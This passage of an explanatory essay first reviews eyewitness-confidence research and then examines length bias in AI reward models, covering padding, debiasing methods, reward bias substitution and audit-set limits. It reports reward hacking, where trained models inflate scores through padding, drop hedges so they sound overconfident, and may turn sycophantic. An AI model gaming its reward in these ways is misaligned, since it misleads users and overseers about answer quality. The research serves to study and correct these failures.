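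Even those percentages understate what confidence is worth to a court. They count it as an error when a witness picks a *filler*, someone the police have put in the lineup knowing he is innocent. Nobody prosecutes a filler, so a juror already knows that the witness in front of her didn't make that mistake. In 2015 Laura Mickes proposed a plot that leaves fillers out. If witnesses with confidence $c$ identify $G_c$ guilty suspects and $I_c$ innocent ones, then

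$$\text{accuracy at confidence } c = \frac{G_c}{G_c + I_c}.$$

In most experiments, the lineups without the culprit have no designated innocent suspect. Wixted and Wells therefore usually estimated $I_c$ by dividing the number of wrong picks from these lineups by the number of people in each, since an innocent suspect in a fair lineup of six should attract about a sixth of the wrong picks. Across 15 experiments, suspect identifications were right 97.1 per cent of the time at the highest confidence and 63.7 per cent at the lowest. Guessing would have given about 50 per cent, because about half the lineups contained the culprit. An identification made with the highest confidence therefore multiplied the odds of guilt by about 33, and one made with the lowest by less than 2.

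The change came from analysing the data differently rather than from better witnesses. Wixted and Wells also obtained the original data from three of the 30 experiments that Sporer pooled. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy in those three was 0.37, but accuracy rose from 61 per cent at the lowest confidence to 97 per cent at the highest.

### Five conditions

Wixted and Wells claim this accuracy only for a witness's first identification, and only under conditions they call "pristine":

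1. The lineup contains one suspect, and the rest are fillers.
2. The suspect doesn't stand out.
3. The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
4. The officer running the lineup doesn't know which person is the suspect.
5. The officer records the witness's confidence at once.

When a witness who is guessing picks a filler, the mistake is obvious. Everyone in Thompson's first lineup was a suspect, so a wrong guess would not have been obvious.

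Fillers are little use if the suspect stands out among them. Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) showed people a film of a culprit with a distinctive feature such as a black eye. If only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, confident identifications were right about 66 per cent of the time. If everyone had it, or the experimenters covered that part of every face, the figure was about 86 per cent. In the unfair lineup, a witness who remembered little except the black eye could confidently pick the suspect because he had one.

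Police can create the same problem without meaning to. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a man who looked strikingly like him. He had become a suspect because he resembled a sketch the victim had helped to make. When she then recognised him, her confidence may have come from a genuine memory match, but the police had already used her memory to find him, so the match was much weaker evidence of guilt than it seemed. Wixted and Wells recommend that the fillers in such cases resemble the sketch too.

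### "Good, you identified the suspect"

Feedback can raise a witness's confidence without changing how well the face she picked matches her memory. *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, by Wells, Olson and Charman, describes the first experiments on this, which Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield published in 1998. Participants tried to identify a culprit from a lineup that didn't include him, so every identification was wrong. The experimenters then told some of them, at random, "Good, you identified the suspect." They told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing.

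The experimenters then asked everyone how certain they had been *at the time of the identification*. The people they had congratulated remembered being more certain than those who had heard nothing, and the people they had corrected remembered being less certain. Although the feedback came after they had seen the crime, it also changed what people said about how good their view had been and how closely they had paid attention.

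In *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later*, Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014) combined studies with 7,000 participants and found that confirming feedback had large effects. According to the National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, it raised remembered certainty and willingness to testify by 0.98 standard deviations each, the reported quality of the view by 0.58 and reported attention by 0.48. If the answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.98 means that the average witness who received the feedback remembered being more certain than about five in six of those who received none.

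Wells and Bradfield argue that the effect occurs because witnesses don't form a clear memory of how sure they are. When asked later, they work it out from what they now believe. A witness who thinks she picked the right man infers that she must have seen him well. In a 1999 experiment, the effect largely disappeared when witnesses first spent three minutes thinking privately about how sure they were and how good their view had been.

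Wells and colleagues expected that delaying feedback would protect witnesses from its effects by giving them time to think. They showed 253 students a one-minute film of a man dropping a bomb down an air shaft, and all of them picked an innocent person from the lineup. Some students received feedback immediately and others two days later. Confirming feedback inflated their memories of having been certain in both groups, and the delay made no reliable difference. Disconfirming feedback did not distort their memories in this experiment. A detective who says nothing at the lineup could therefore still distort a witness's memory by confirming the choice later.

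A lineup administrator can raise a witness's confidence without telling her she chose well. Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) led some administrators to believe that the culprit was in a particular position in the lineup. The culprit was never in the lineup, but witnesses who picked that position were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no expectations. The administrators had a script and all denied giving any feedback, and 95 per cent of the witnesses believed they had received none.

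In the table of 200 suspects, witnesses identified 78, of whom 63 were guilty and 15 innocent. "I'm certain" had a likelihood ratio of 18.5, and 95 per cent of the witnesses who said it were right. If an officer congratulated all 78 witnesses and they all became certain, the ratio would fall to 4.2, and 81 per cent would be right. But 4.2 is also the ratio for identifications when confidence is ignored, so a juror who knows that the witness picked the suspect would learn nothing more from her certainty.

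In practice the feedback doesn't make every witness equally sure, but it raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones. How much "I'm certain" counts as evidence therefore depends on what led the witness to say it. If Thompson had said it when she first saw Cotton's photograph in a fair lineup, it would have been strong evidence against him. When she said it at the trial, it was no stronger evidence than the "I think" she had started with. She was honest both times, and she even wrote in 2000 that she had been completely confident when she picked out his photograph.

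The officer might have encouraged the witness because of good evidence, such as a fingerprint. The witness's new certainty would then be indirect evidence of guilt. But like the agreement of the guru's follower, it would add nothing for jurors who had also heard about the fingerprint.

In *Manson v. Braithwaite* (1977), the US Supreme Court endorsed a witness's certainty, view and attention as factors in judging an identification. Hearing "good" after the identification can improve her account of all three, so American courts can easily count that one remark several times. The Supreme Court did specify her certainty at the time of the identification, but she is likely to misremember it if nobody wrote it down.

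### What the exoneration records show

The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied convictions that DNA testing later overturned. According to Wixted and Wells, in every case he examined that involved a mistaken eyewitness, the witness was highly confident at trial. In most of those cases, the witness had at first hesitated, picked a filler, or picked nobody.

These records cover only mistaken witnesses. They suggest that such witnesses often start out unsure, but they can't show how often unsure witnesses are mistaken, because Garrett's cases exclude everyone who hesitated and was right. That figure comes from the experiments. The records do show that a witness's confidence at trial is no safeguard against a wrongful conviction. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* adds that researchers have rarely found an exoneration case in which the witness was wrong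 but highly confident on the first test. That fits the experiments, though researchers may have missed such cases where the police didn't record a confidence statement.

### Outside the laboratory

Police usually can't be certain whether an identification was right, so researchers estimate accuracy indirectly. In 2013 the Houston Police Department's robbery division ran 348 six-person lineups in which the investigators didn't know who the suspect was. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers and one suspect, so if an innocent suspect is as likely as any one filler to attract a mistaken witness, about three of the 72 suspects were innocent. The estimated accuracy is therefore 96 per cent, close to the laboratory figure.

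The estimate depends on the lineups being fair. The researchers checked 30 of them by giving people only the suspect's description and asking them to pick him out. These people picked the suspect 18 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce, but the researchers did not check the other lineups.

A confident identification is also weaker evidence if many of the suspects police put in lineups are innocent. Statistical modelling suggested that only 35 per cent of the Houston lineups contained the culprit. Wixted and Wells combine that figure with accuracy data from a laboratory study of fair lineups, and calculate that confident witnesses would be right about 90 per cent of the time and hesitant ones 63 per cent. If only one lineup in ten contained the culprit, even an identification with a likelihood ratio of 33 would have just a 79 per cent chance of being right. This is a realistic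 worry, because more than a third of American investigators in a national survey thought they needed no evidence against a person before putting him in a lineup.

Psychologists also disagree about how much the five conditions matter. *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, a comment by Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), argues that confidence can indicate accuracy even when the conditions fail, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. If so, jurors might learn more from a witness's confidence than from whether the police followed the rules. Confident witnesses may well be right more often than hesitant ones in the same unfair lineup. But jurors also need to know how often confident witnesses are right, and the black-eye experiment found a gap of 20 percentage points in accuracy between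 equally confident witnesses in fair and unfair lineups.

The conditions have often been missing in practice. As recently as 2001, no American jurisdiction used officers who didn't know the suspect's identity to run lineups. By 2017 only eight states had laws requiring it, though others had adopted the practice by different means. Loftus and Greenspan (2017), in another comment, credit the synthesis with important new findings, but jurors can't apply them if nobody recorded how sure the witness was at first.

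Later research mostly supports the synthesis. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* takes the synthesis's claim that confident witnesses are "remarkably accurate" to mean at least 95 per cent. The fair lineups in the black-eye experiment reached only 86 per cent, and Wixted and Wells admit that they see no obvious reason why. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* reports that poor viewing conditions make confident identifications much rarer but only somewhat less accurate, so witnesses who saw the culprit badly apparently tend to know it. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* found that confident identifications were highly accurate in both age groups.

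*The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* found that confidence was still a good guide to accuracy in second lineups held six or ten days after the crime. That is a better result than the advice to rely only on the first test would suggest. However, confident witnesses tended to repeat their first choice whether it was right or wrong, so a second confident identification does not independently confirm the first.

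Police also use *showups*, in which they show the witness a single person, with no fillers. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* examined records from two American law enforcement agencies and found that more confident identifications generally went with stronger evidence from other sources. Accuracy, as judged by that evidence, didn't improve between moderate and high confidence. The overall pattern is encouraging, but feedback could have produced part of it if some witnesses had heard about the other evidence before saying how sure they were.

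### What jurors do with it

Jurors tend to believe confident witnesses, but not unconditionally. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on what happens when a witness makes a mistake. In the second, which The Psychologist describes, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible than the cautious one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the cautious witness more credible.

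Tenney and colleagues think that people were judging the witnesses' calibration. Likelihood ratios show why people's reaction makes sense. Suppose a well-calibrated witness is wrong 5 per cent of the time when she says she is sure, and a badly calibrated one is wrong 40 per cent of the time. A confident mistake is then eight times as likely to come from the badly calibrated witness. If both are wrong 40 per cent of the time when they say they are unsure, a cautious mistake is equally likely to come from either.

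In related experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, people cared whether a witness had been justified in believing what she said. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which witness they believed. People seem to learn to judge witnesses this way, since *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that adults gave less credence to badly calibrated informants but five- and six-year-olds did not.

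The participants in these experiments could use calibration because the experimenters showed them a mistake the witness had made, but Cotton's jurors had no such help. Feedback also makes calibration harder to use, because it can inflate a witness's confidence in her identification while leaving her well calibrated about everything else. A lawyer could question her about the date, the street and the weather, and find that she hesitated only when she was wrong. The jurors would then have good reason to trust her confidence in general, and would trust it about the identification too. They would need a record of what she said when she first picked out the defendant to see that she had become more confident since.

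## Length in reward models: thoroughness or padding

In 1966 Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, described a computer program for grading school essays. He distinguished "trins", the intrinsic qualities that human graders care about, such as fluency and good diction, from "proxes", the proxies that a computer could count. The number of words in an essay was a prox for fluency. Page's program found the weighted sum of proxes that best matched the human grades and applied it to new essays. Its grades agreed with those of the human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with one another. But a student who knew how the program worked could have raised his grade by writing more.

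A reward model also predicts human judgements from a text. It learns to use length, without being programmed to, if the annotators who compared the answers in its training pairs tended to choose the longer one.

### How length gets into the score

Imagine a crude reward model that can see only which answer in a pair is longer, and gives that answer a bonus of $d$. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the probability that an annotator prefers the first of two answers is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, so this model predicts that the longer answer wins with probability $\sigma(d)$. Training adjusts $d$ until the prediction matches $q$, the share of pairs in which annotators really chose the longer answer:

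$$d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The bonus is zero if longer answers win half the time and 0.41 if they win 60 per cent of the time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that annotators who judged relevance in Hindi preferred the longer answer 85.6 per cent of the time, which would make the bonus 1.78.

A real reward model reads the words as well. If its score includes a length term $bL$, each training pair changes $b$ in proportion to

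$$(1-p)\,(L_{\text{chosen}} - L_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to the annotator's choice. Pairs in which the annotator chose the longer answer raise $b$, and pairs in which she chose the shorter one lower it. A pair hardly matters if the model can already predict her choice from the content, because $p$ is then close to 1. Length therefore gets most of its weight from pairs whose content doesn't tell the model why the annotator chose as she did.

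Language models used as judges can rely on length more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* also tested such judges, and when annotators called a pair a tie but the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers was 11.3 points stronger than the annotators', although two smaller models had a slightly weaker preference than the annotators. Picking the longer of two equally good answers does no harm to someone who just needs one of them, but it does more harm in training, because a model then gets a higher score for words that the annotators thought made no difference.

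### Necessary steps and padding

Some of an answer's length comes from necessary steps, and the rest is padding that an editor could cut without loss. Nearly all of Ruth's 120 words about the backup disk were necessary, because a customer who wants to check her sum needs the number of copies and the size of each. Colin's words were nearly all padding, like the bored contractor's pasted pages, which led the manager to a true verdict by a deviant chain. What counts as necessary depends on the question. If the customer had asked only for a yes or no, an editor could have cut most of Ruth's reply too.

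A reward model can learn to recognise crude repetition like Colin's, but padding that looks like explanation is harder to recognise. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. One is correct and takes two sentences. The other uses bold type and several paragraphs, and attributes the colour to an "autumn hormone" that doesn't exist. The reward model FsfairX scored the wrong answer at −3.03 and the right one at −3.05. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that gap means the two answers are almost equally likely to be preferred, but a developer who used the scores to label training data would still mark the wrong answer as better.

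It can be quite reasonable for a scorer to give credit for length, as a small model shows. Let $K$ be how well an author knows the subject. Knowledge raises both the quality of the content, $Q$, and the length, $L$. The scorer can't observe $K$ or $Q$. It has only a rough impression of the quality, $S$, and a word count:

$$Q = K + u, \qquad L = K + v, \qquad S = Q + e.$$

Let $K$, $u$ and $v$ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the scorer's error $e$ have variance $n$. The best estimate of quality is then

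$$E[Q \mid S, L] = \frac{3S + nL}{3 + 2n}.$$

If the scorer reads perfectly, $n$ is 0 and length gets no weight, because it adds no information once the content is understood, as with the database administrator who understood both replies. With $n = 1$, the estimate is $0.6S + 0.2L$. With $n = 4$, the weights are about 0.27 and 0.36, so length counts for more than the scorer's impression of the content. A scorer that reads badly is therefore right to rely on length, provided that the answers come from such authors.

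Suppose an author adds five units of padding without changing the scorer's impression of the content. With $n = 1$, the score rises by 1, but the quality stays the same. Length has weight in the score because it usually reflects knowledge, which the padding does not. Statisticians call this the difference between seeing and doing. Seeing that an answer is long raises the probability that it is good, but making it longer doesn't. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) attributes reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving people what they wanted, to a failure to distinguish seeing from doing.

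Padding would not affect comparisons between answers if every author added the same amount. It does harm when the amount varies. If it varies independently of knowledge, with a variance of 5, the best weight for length falls from 0.2 to 0.05. A scorer that keeps using 0.2 will then often rank a worse answer above a better one because the worse one has more padding.

### What training does to the likelihood ratio

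When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually add a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving too far from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best the model can do under that penalty:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

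Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the original model's probability of writing answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Suppose two answers have the same content, but one has padding that adds 0.2 to its score. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the padded answer's probability relative to the plain one by $e^2$, or about 7.4, even if both answers are wrong.

Optimisation pressure pushes a model to produce whatever raises its score. This can also improve quality, but a reward for sounding thorough can't teach a model a fact it doesn't know, while the model can easily write another paragraph. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on an ordinary reward model's scores, and the trained model's answers became about a third longer.

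In the invented table of a hundred answers, 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of incorrect ones were detailed, so detail raised the probability of correctness from 0.60 to 0.75. If training makes 80 per cent of the incorrect answers detailed as well, 32 of the 80 detailed answers are wrong, compared with 16 of 64 before. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80/0.80 = 1, and the probability that a detailed answer is correct returns to 0.60. A lack of detail is no longer a warning sign either, because 12 of the 20 answers without it are correct, which is also 60 per cent.

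The correct answers are as thorough as before. Their detail has lost its value as evidence only because the wrong answers have changed, just as Ruth's detail lost its value under the 120-word rule.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a similar loss among models that judge answers to questions about pictures. These judges tend to favour the more informative answer, even if it contradicts the picture. In the original test data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32 per cent of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that ignored the picture and always picked the more informative answer would have scored 68 per cent on the original data and 50 per cent after rebalancing, so good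 results on the original data were little evidence that the judges were using the pictures.

### Is length spurious?

Several recent papers use causal diagrams to argue that a reward model shouldn't respond to length. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) compares the correlation between length and quality to the one between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which national wealth may explain. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts length among the "context-free" features of an answer, which it assumes are independent of the prompt. That assumption fits Colin's reply but not Ruth's, whose length depended on the question.

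Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide a reward model's internal representation of an answer into a causal part, which determines the score, and a non-causal part, which is supposed to absorb features such as length. During training, a second predictor tries to guess the preferred answer from the non-causal part, and the reward model adjusts so that it can't. The aim is to make the score $r$ independent of the non-causal features $z^{nc}$, which they write as

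$$r \perp\!\!\!\perp z^{nc}.$$

They explain this as meaning that changing the length alone shouldn't change the score, but statistical independence is a stronger requirement. In the small model above, a perfect scorer would output $Q$. Padding wouldn't change its score, but the score would still be correlated with length because knowledge raises both. Forcing that correlation to zero would make the scorer worse.

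With $n = 1$, the imperfect scorer ranks 82 per cent of pairs correctly if it uses length in the best way, and 80 per cent if it ignores length and uses only its impression of the content. To make its score uncorrelated with length, it has to use $S - L/2$, which lowers its accuracy to 73 per cent because it penalises authors for having a lot to say. These figures depend on the invented variances, but they suggest that ignoring length may reduce accuracy only slightly, while removing every correlation with length reduces it much more.

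Bu and colleagues think developers should let length keep some influence on a reward model's scores because the length people want depends on the question. They used WebGPT, a collection of human comparisons between answers to open-domain questions, to test two established ways of removing that influence. One balances the training data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. The other, ODIN, trains separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score. Their own method keeps both scores and learns from the prompt how much weight to give length.

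| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Failures where annotators chose the shorter answer | Failures where annotators chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64% | 19% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37% | 44% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39% | 45% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 47% | 30% |

On pairs where annotators chose the longer answer, which the paper calls "length-sensitive", failures more than doubled when either established method removed the influence of length. The drop in overall accuracy, of 3 to 4 points, is a better measure of the harm. Because the paper sorts the pairs by which answer won, any reward model that relies less on length will tend to fail more often on these pairs and less often on the others. The adaptive model's score also has almost no overall correlation with length, perhaps because it rises with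 length on some prompts and falls on others. So a low overall correlation with length doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

The loss of accuracy also varied with the subject. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, the two established methods lowered accuracy from 60.7 to about 54 per cent. On a set of general dialogues they lowered it by less than half a point, but they also left much of the correlation with length in place. The adaptive method did better than both throughout, but it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model on the Stack Exchange questions, and on WebGPT with two other base models.

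Other tests favour removing some of length's influence. Shinoda and colleagues subtracted a thousandth of a point per character from FsfairX's scores. On the benchmark RewardBench, this made FsfairX 1.7 points less accurate on pairs whose better answer was longer and 7.2 points more accurate where it was shorter, and raised overall accuracy from 86.7 to 89.7 per cent. They also tried the method of *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which estimates from a large set of scores how much of each score is due to length and subtracts that amount. On RM-Bench, another benchmark, accuracy fell from 88 to 60 per cent where the better answer was more stylish and rose from 50 to 80 per cent where it was plainer. Overall accuracy stayed at 71 per cent because the correction introduced about as many mistakes as it fixed.

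A cruder correction for length can do more damage to a reward model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gave less weight to training pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and more weight to pairs in which it was shorter. The resulting reward model lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. The paper's own method, which estimates how each pair affects the model, lost 1.5. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody tuned the length-only version. Methods based on the assumption that every extra word adds the same amount to the score may also remove the wrong amount, since the first hundred words of an answer are more likely to be necessary than the fifth hundred. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fits a curve to the relationship between length and score.

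These accuracy figures can't show whether length is spurious, because they measure agreement with labels that people chose. If annotators prefer padded answers, a reward model that learns to ignore padding will disagree with them more often, and its measured accuracy will fall even though the model has improved. Bu and colleagues would say that the annotators wanted the longer answer, while Kim and colleagues would say that its length misled them. Both could be right about different pairs of answers.

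Length and quality can also be so closely linked in the data that nobody can tell which one the judges responded to. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better output was the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons shown to human judges. The judges preferred the better output only 66.9 per cent of the time, so always choosing the longer one would have been much more accurate. Twelve of them later judged pairs again after the researchers reversed which output was longer, but the paper acknowledges that changing the length may also have changed the quality.

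### The same content at two lengths

A better test keeps the content fixed and changes only the length. Kim and colleagues take two answers, A and B, where a reward model prefers A. They rewrite each to about the other's length, for example by deleting filler and repetition from the longer one, and a classifier checks that the meaning hasn't changed. If more than half of the rewrites reverse the reward model's preference, they conclude that length caused the preference. They then retrain the model to prefer B to the rewritten A.

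This works well for Colin's reply, which an editor can shorten to four words without losing anything. Shortening Ruth's that much would remove the calculation, so a reversed preference could be a response to the missing steps. The classifier should catch this, but it might miss it because "Yes, it will fit" and Ruth's full reply have, in a sense, the same meaning. The method also assumes that any preference between answers of the same length reflects the quality of their content, when it could equally reflect how confident they sound.

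School mathematics avoids some of these difficulties because a solution is either correct or incorrect, regardless of what annotators think. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model attempt each problem in a standard set a hundred times. For each problem, they took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words), then had the same model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

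Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, and none chose the correct solution equally often when it was concise and when it was verbose. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise but usually chose it when it was verbose, apparently responding to length rather than correct mathematics. Several newer models did the opposite, choosing the correct solution less often when it was verbose. Their developers had selected the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and the researchers suggest that this selection overcorrected.

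The newer models may not have been reacting to length alone, because a small language model that rewrites a solution at nearly three times its length has many chances to introduce a confusing step. It is also reasonable to prefer the concise version of a correct solution, since most readers would. In Wittgenstein's terms, brevity can be a criterion of a good answer even if it isn't a symptom of a correct one. The mistake is to let brevity outweigh correctness. Fein and colleagues similarly aim for a reward model that may have a preference about length, as long as verbosity by itself doesn't make it prefer a wrong answer.

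To correct this, they compute the average difference between the reward model's internal activity on verbose and concise versions of the same solutions, then remove that component when the model scores an answer. This reduced the gap between verbose and concise solutions in both directions without making the model less accurate on the concise ones.

### When the bias moves somewhere else

After a reward model's preference for length is removed, training still favors anything else that raises the language model's score. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the language model may come to rely on another surface feature instead, and call this *reward bias substitution*.

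They start by defining a spurious feature. Let $R$ be the true quality of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ a list of its features. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious, on a given body of answers, if

$$E\big[R(x,y) \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big] \text{ does not depend on } \phi_i.$$

In other words, a spurious feature adds no information once the prompt and the other features are known. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on which other features are listed. In the small model above, length is spurious if the list includes the real quality of the content, and informative if it includes only the scorer's rough impression. It also depends on the collection of answers, since length could be redundant in one and useful in another. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a partly informative feature such as length may not count as spurious by this definition. They say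 that, in practice, developers who set out to remove a feature have already declared it spurious.

To see what happens when developers discourage length, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and becomes more likely to write the ones that scored above the group's average. The prompts came from a public collection called UltraFeedback, and each run lasted 600 steps. The reward was

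$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100},$$

where $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments a model writes. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8, and did four runs from different random seeds at each setting.

| Average result | No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | Highest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
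| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The third row gives the probability that the model is more confident in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one; at 0.5, its confidence would not help distinguish the two. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the harm. Training on the same reward model without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

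Cutting hedges is an obvious way to shorten an answer. At the highest penalty, leaving out ten tokens such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" gains 0.8 points, which corresponds to a 69 per cent preference under the Bradley-Terry rule. The reward model was already biased against hedges, as Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Developers can also train models to state confidence that matches their accuracy, but this experiment didn't include such training.

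The reason accuracy fell is less clear. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4, and dropping a hedge doesn't make a correct answer wrong. The penalty may also have removed words that the model used to work towards its answer. If so, some of the loss came from cutting necessary steps, which is a more ordinary failure than substitution. Reasoning traces make this different role for length easier to study. The experiment used only one small language model and one reward model.

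A length penalty could affect not only confidence but also sycophancy, a model's readiness to tell people what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to online posts about quarrels in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were on average about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, so one might expect a length penalty to make a model more sycophantic. In the GRPO experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

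### What a fixed test set can't show

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an *audit set*, a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues compare a language model trained on the corrected scores with one trained on the original scores, and sort the possible outcomes by what happens to true quality and to the other spurious features:

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
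|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

An audit set provably can't distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This remains true however many statistics developers calculate from the set, and even if they know the true quality of every answer in it.

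A simplified version of their mathematics shows why. Let the score be $a$ times length plus $b$ times confidence plus $w$ times accuracy, with all three measured in standard deviations. True quality is just $w$ times accuracy, and the developers remove the length term exactly. Write $\rho_{LC}$ for the correlation between length and confidence in the answers that the language model gave before training, and $\rho_{LA}$ for the correlation between length and accuracy. If the features are normally distributed, removing the length term changes the trained model's average confidence and true quality by

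$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}\,a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LA}\,a\,w}{\beta}.$$

Suppose $a$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and $w$ is 1. If the model's longer answers tend to be less confident and more accurate, with correlations of −0.4 and 0.3, the correction raises confidence by 0.4 and lowers quality by 0.3, because the length bonus had been indirectly rewarding accuracy. If another model's longer answers tend to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.3, the same correction raises quality by 0.3. The audit set is identical in both cases because its answers are fixed, while the correlations depend on the model that the developers are about to train.

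A second theorem is that developers can tell the outcomes apart if they also examine the answers the language model gives after training with the original scores and after training with the corrected ones. This is almost true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by how those two sets of answers differ. The theorem also requires developers to know the true quality of the answers and to have listed all the spurious features that matter. They can get fairly close by using questions with known answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two language models and reporting its effect on length, confidence and sycophancy.

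They also retested published corrections on five reward models, this time using each model to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. On a set of general instructions, the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to different prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics, all five ended up favouring longer answers, and one chose correct answers 3.6 percentage points less often.

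Pooling answers from different prompts can hide a length bias, because some prompts call for longer answers than others. A correction may remove the correlation between length and score across prompts but still leave or create a length preference among answers to the same prompt. That preference affects training with GRPO, which compares a model's answers to the same prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these only the retest revealed the drop. Another twelve reported better results after training or selection but didn't measure enough other features to show that no bias had moved. The remaining thirteen didn't measure quality at that stage. None of the 30 measured changes in the confidence of the language model's answers.

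Even so, some of the 30 corrections probably worked as claimed, and the survey applies a standard that nobody had proposed when most of them appeared. Meeting the standard wouldn't be conclusive either, because developers can only rule out a shift to features they thought to measure. A model that can no longer gain from extra words might still learn to use more headings if developers measure only its confidence and sycophancy.

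## Length in reasoning traces: the same feature with the opposite meaning

Many recent language models write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose someone asks such a model about the 2,000-gigabyte backup disk. On one attempt, the trace is three lines long and contains the same calculation as Ruth's reply. On another, the model counts a copy for every day of the year and gets 16,060 gigabytes. It starts again with the thirty nightly copies the customer actually keeps, leaves out the monthly ones, and then corrects that too. Both attempts end in "yes", but an overseer has more reason to worry about the longer one.

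Ruth's reply to the customer was long because she had worked the problem through, but a reasoning trace may be long because the model hasn't solved the problem yet. Hard questions take more steps, which makes traces longer, and models get them wrong more often. Failed attempts also add length, and a model that has already failed several times may well fail again.

### Difficulty as a common cause

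If difficulty were the only link between long traces and wrong answers, it would screen off length for an overseer who knew how hard the question was. Longer traces could even be better on every question and still look worse overall, as in these invented figures:

| | Short traces that end right | Long traces that end right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
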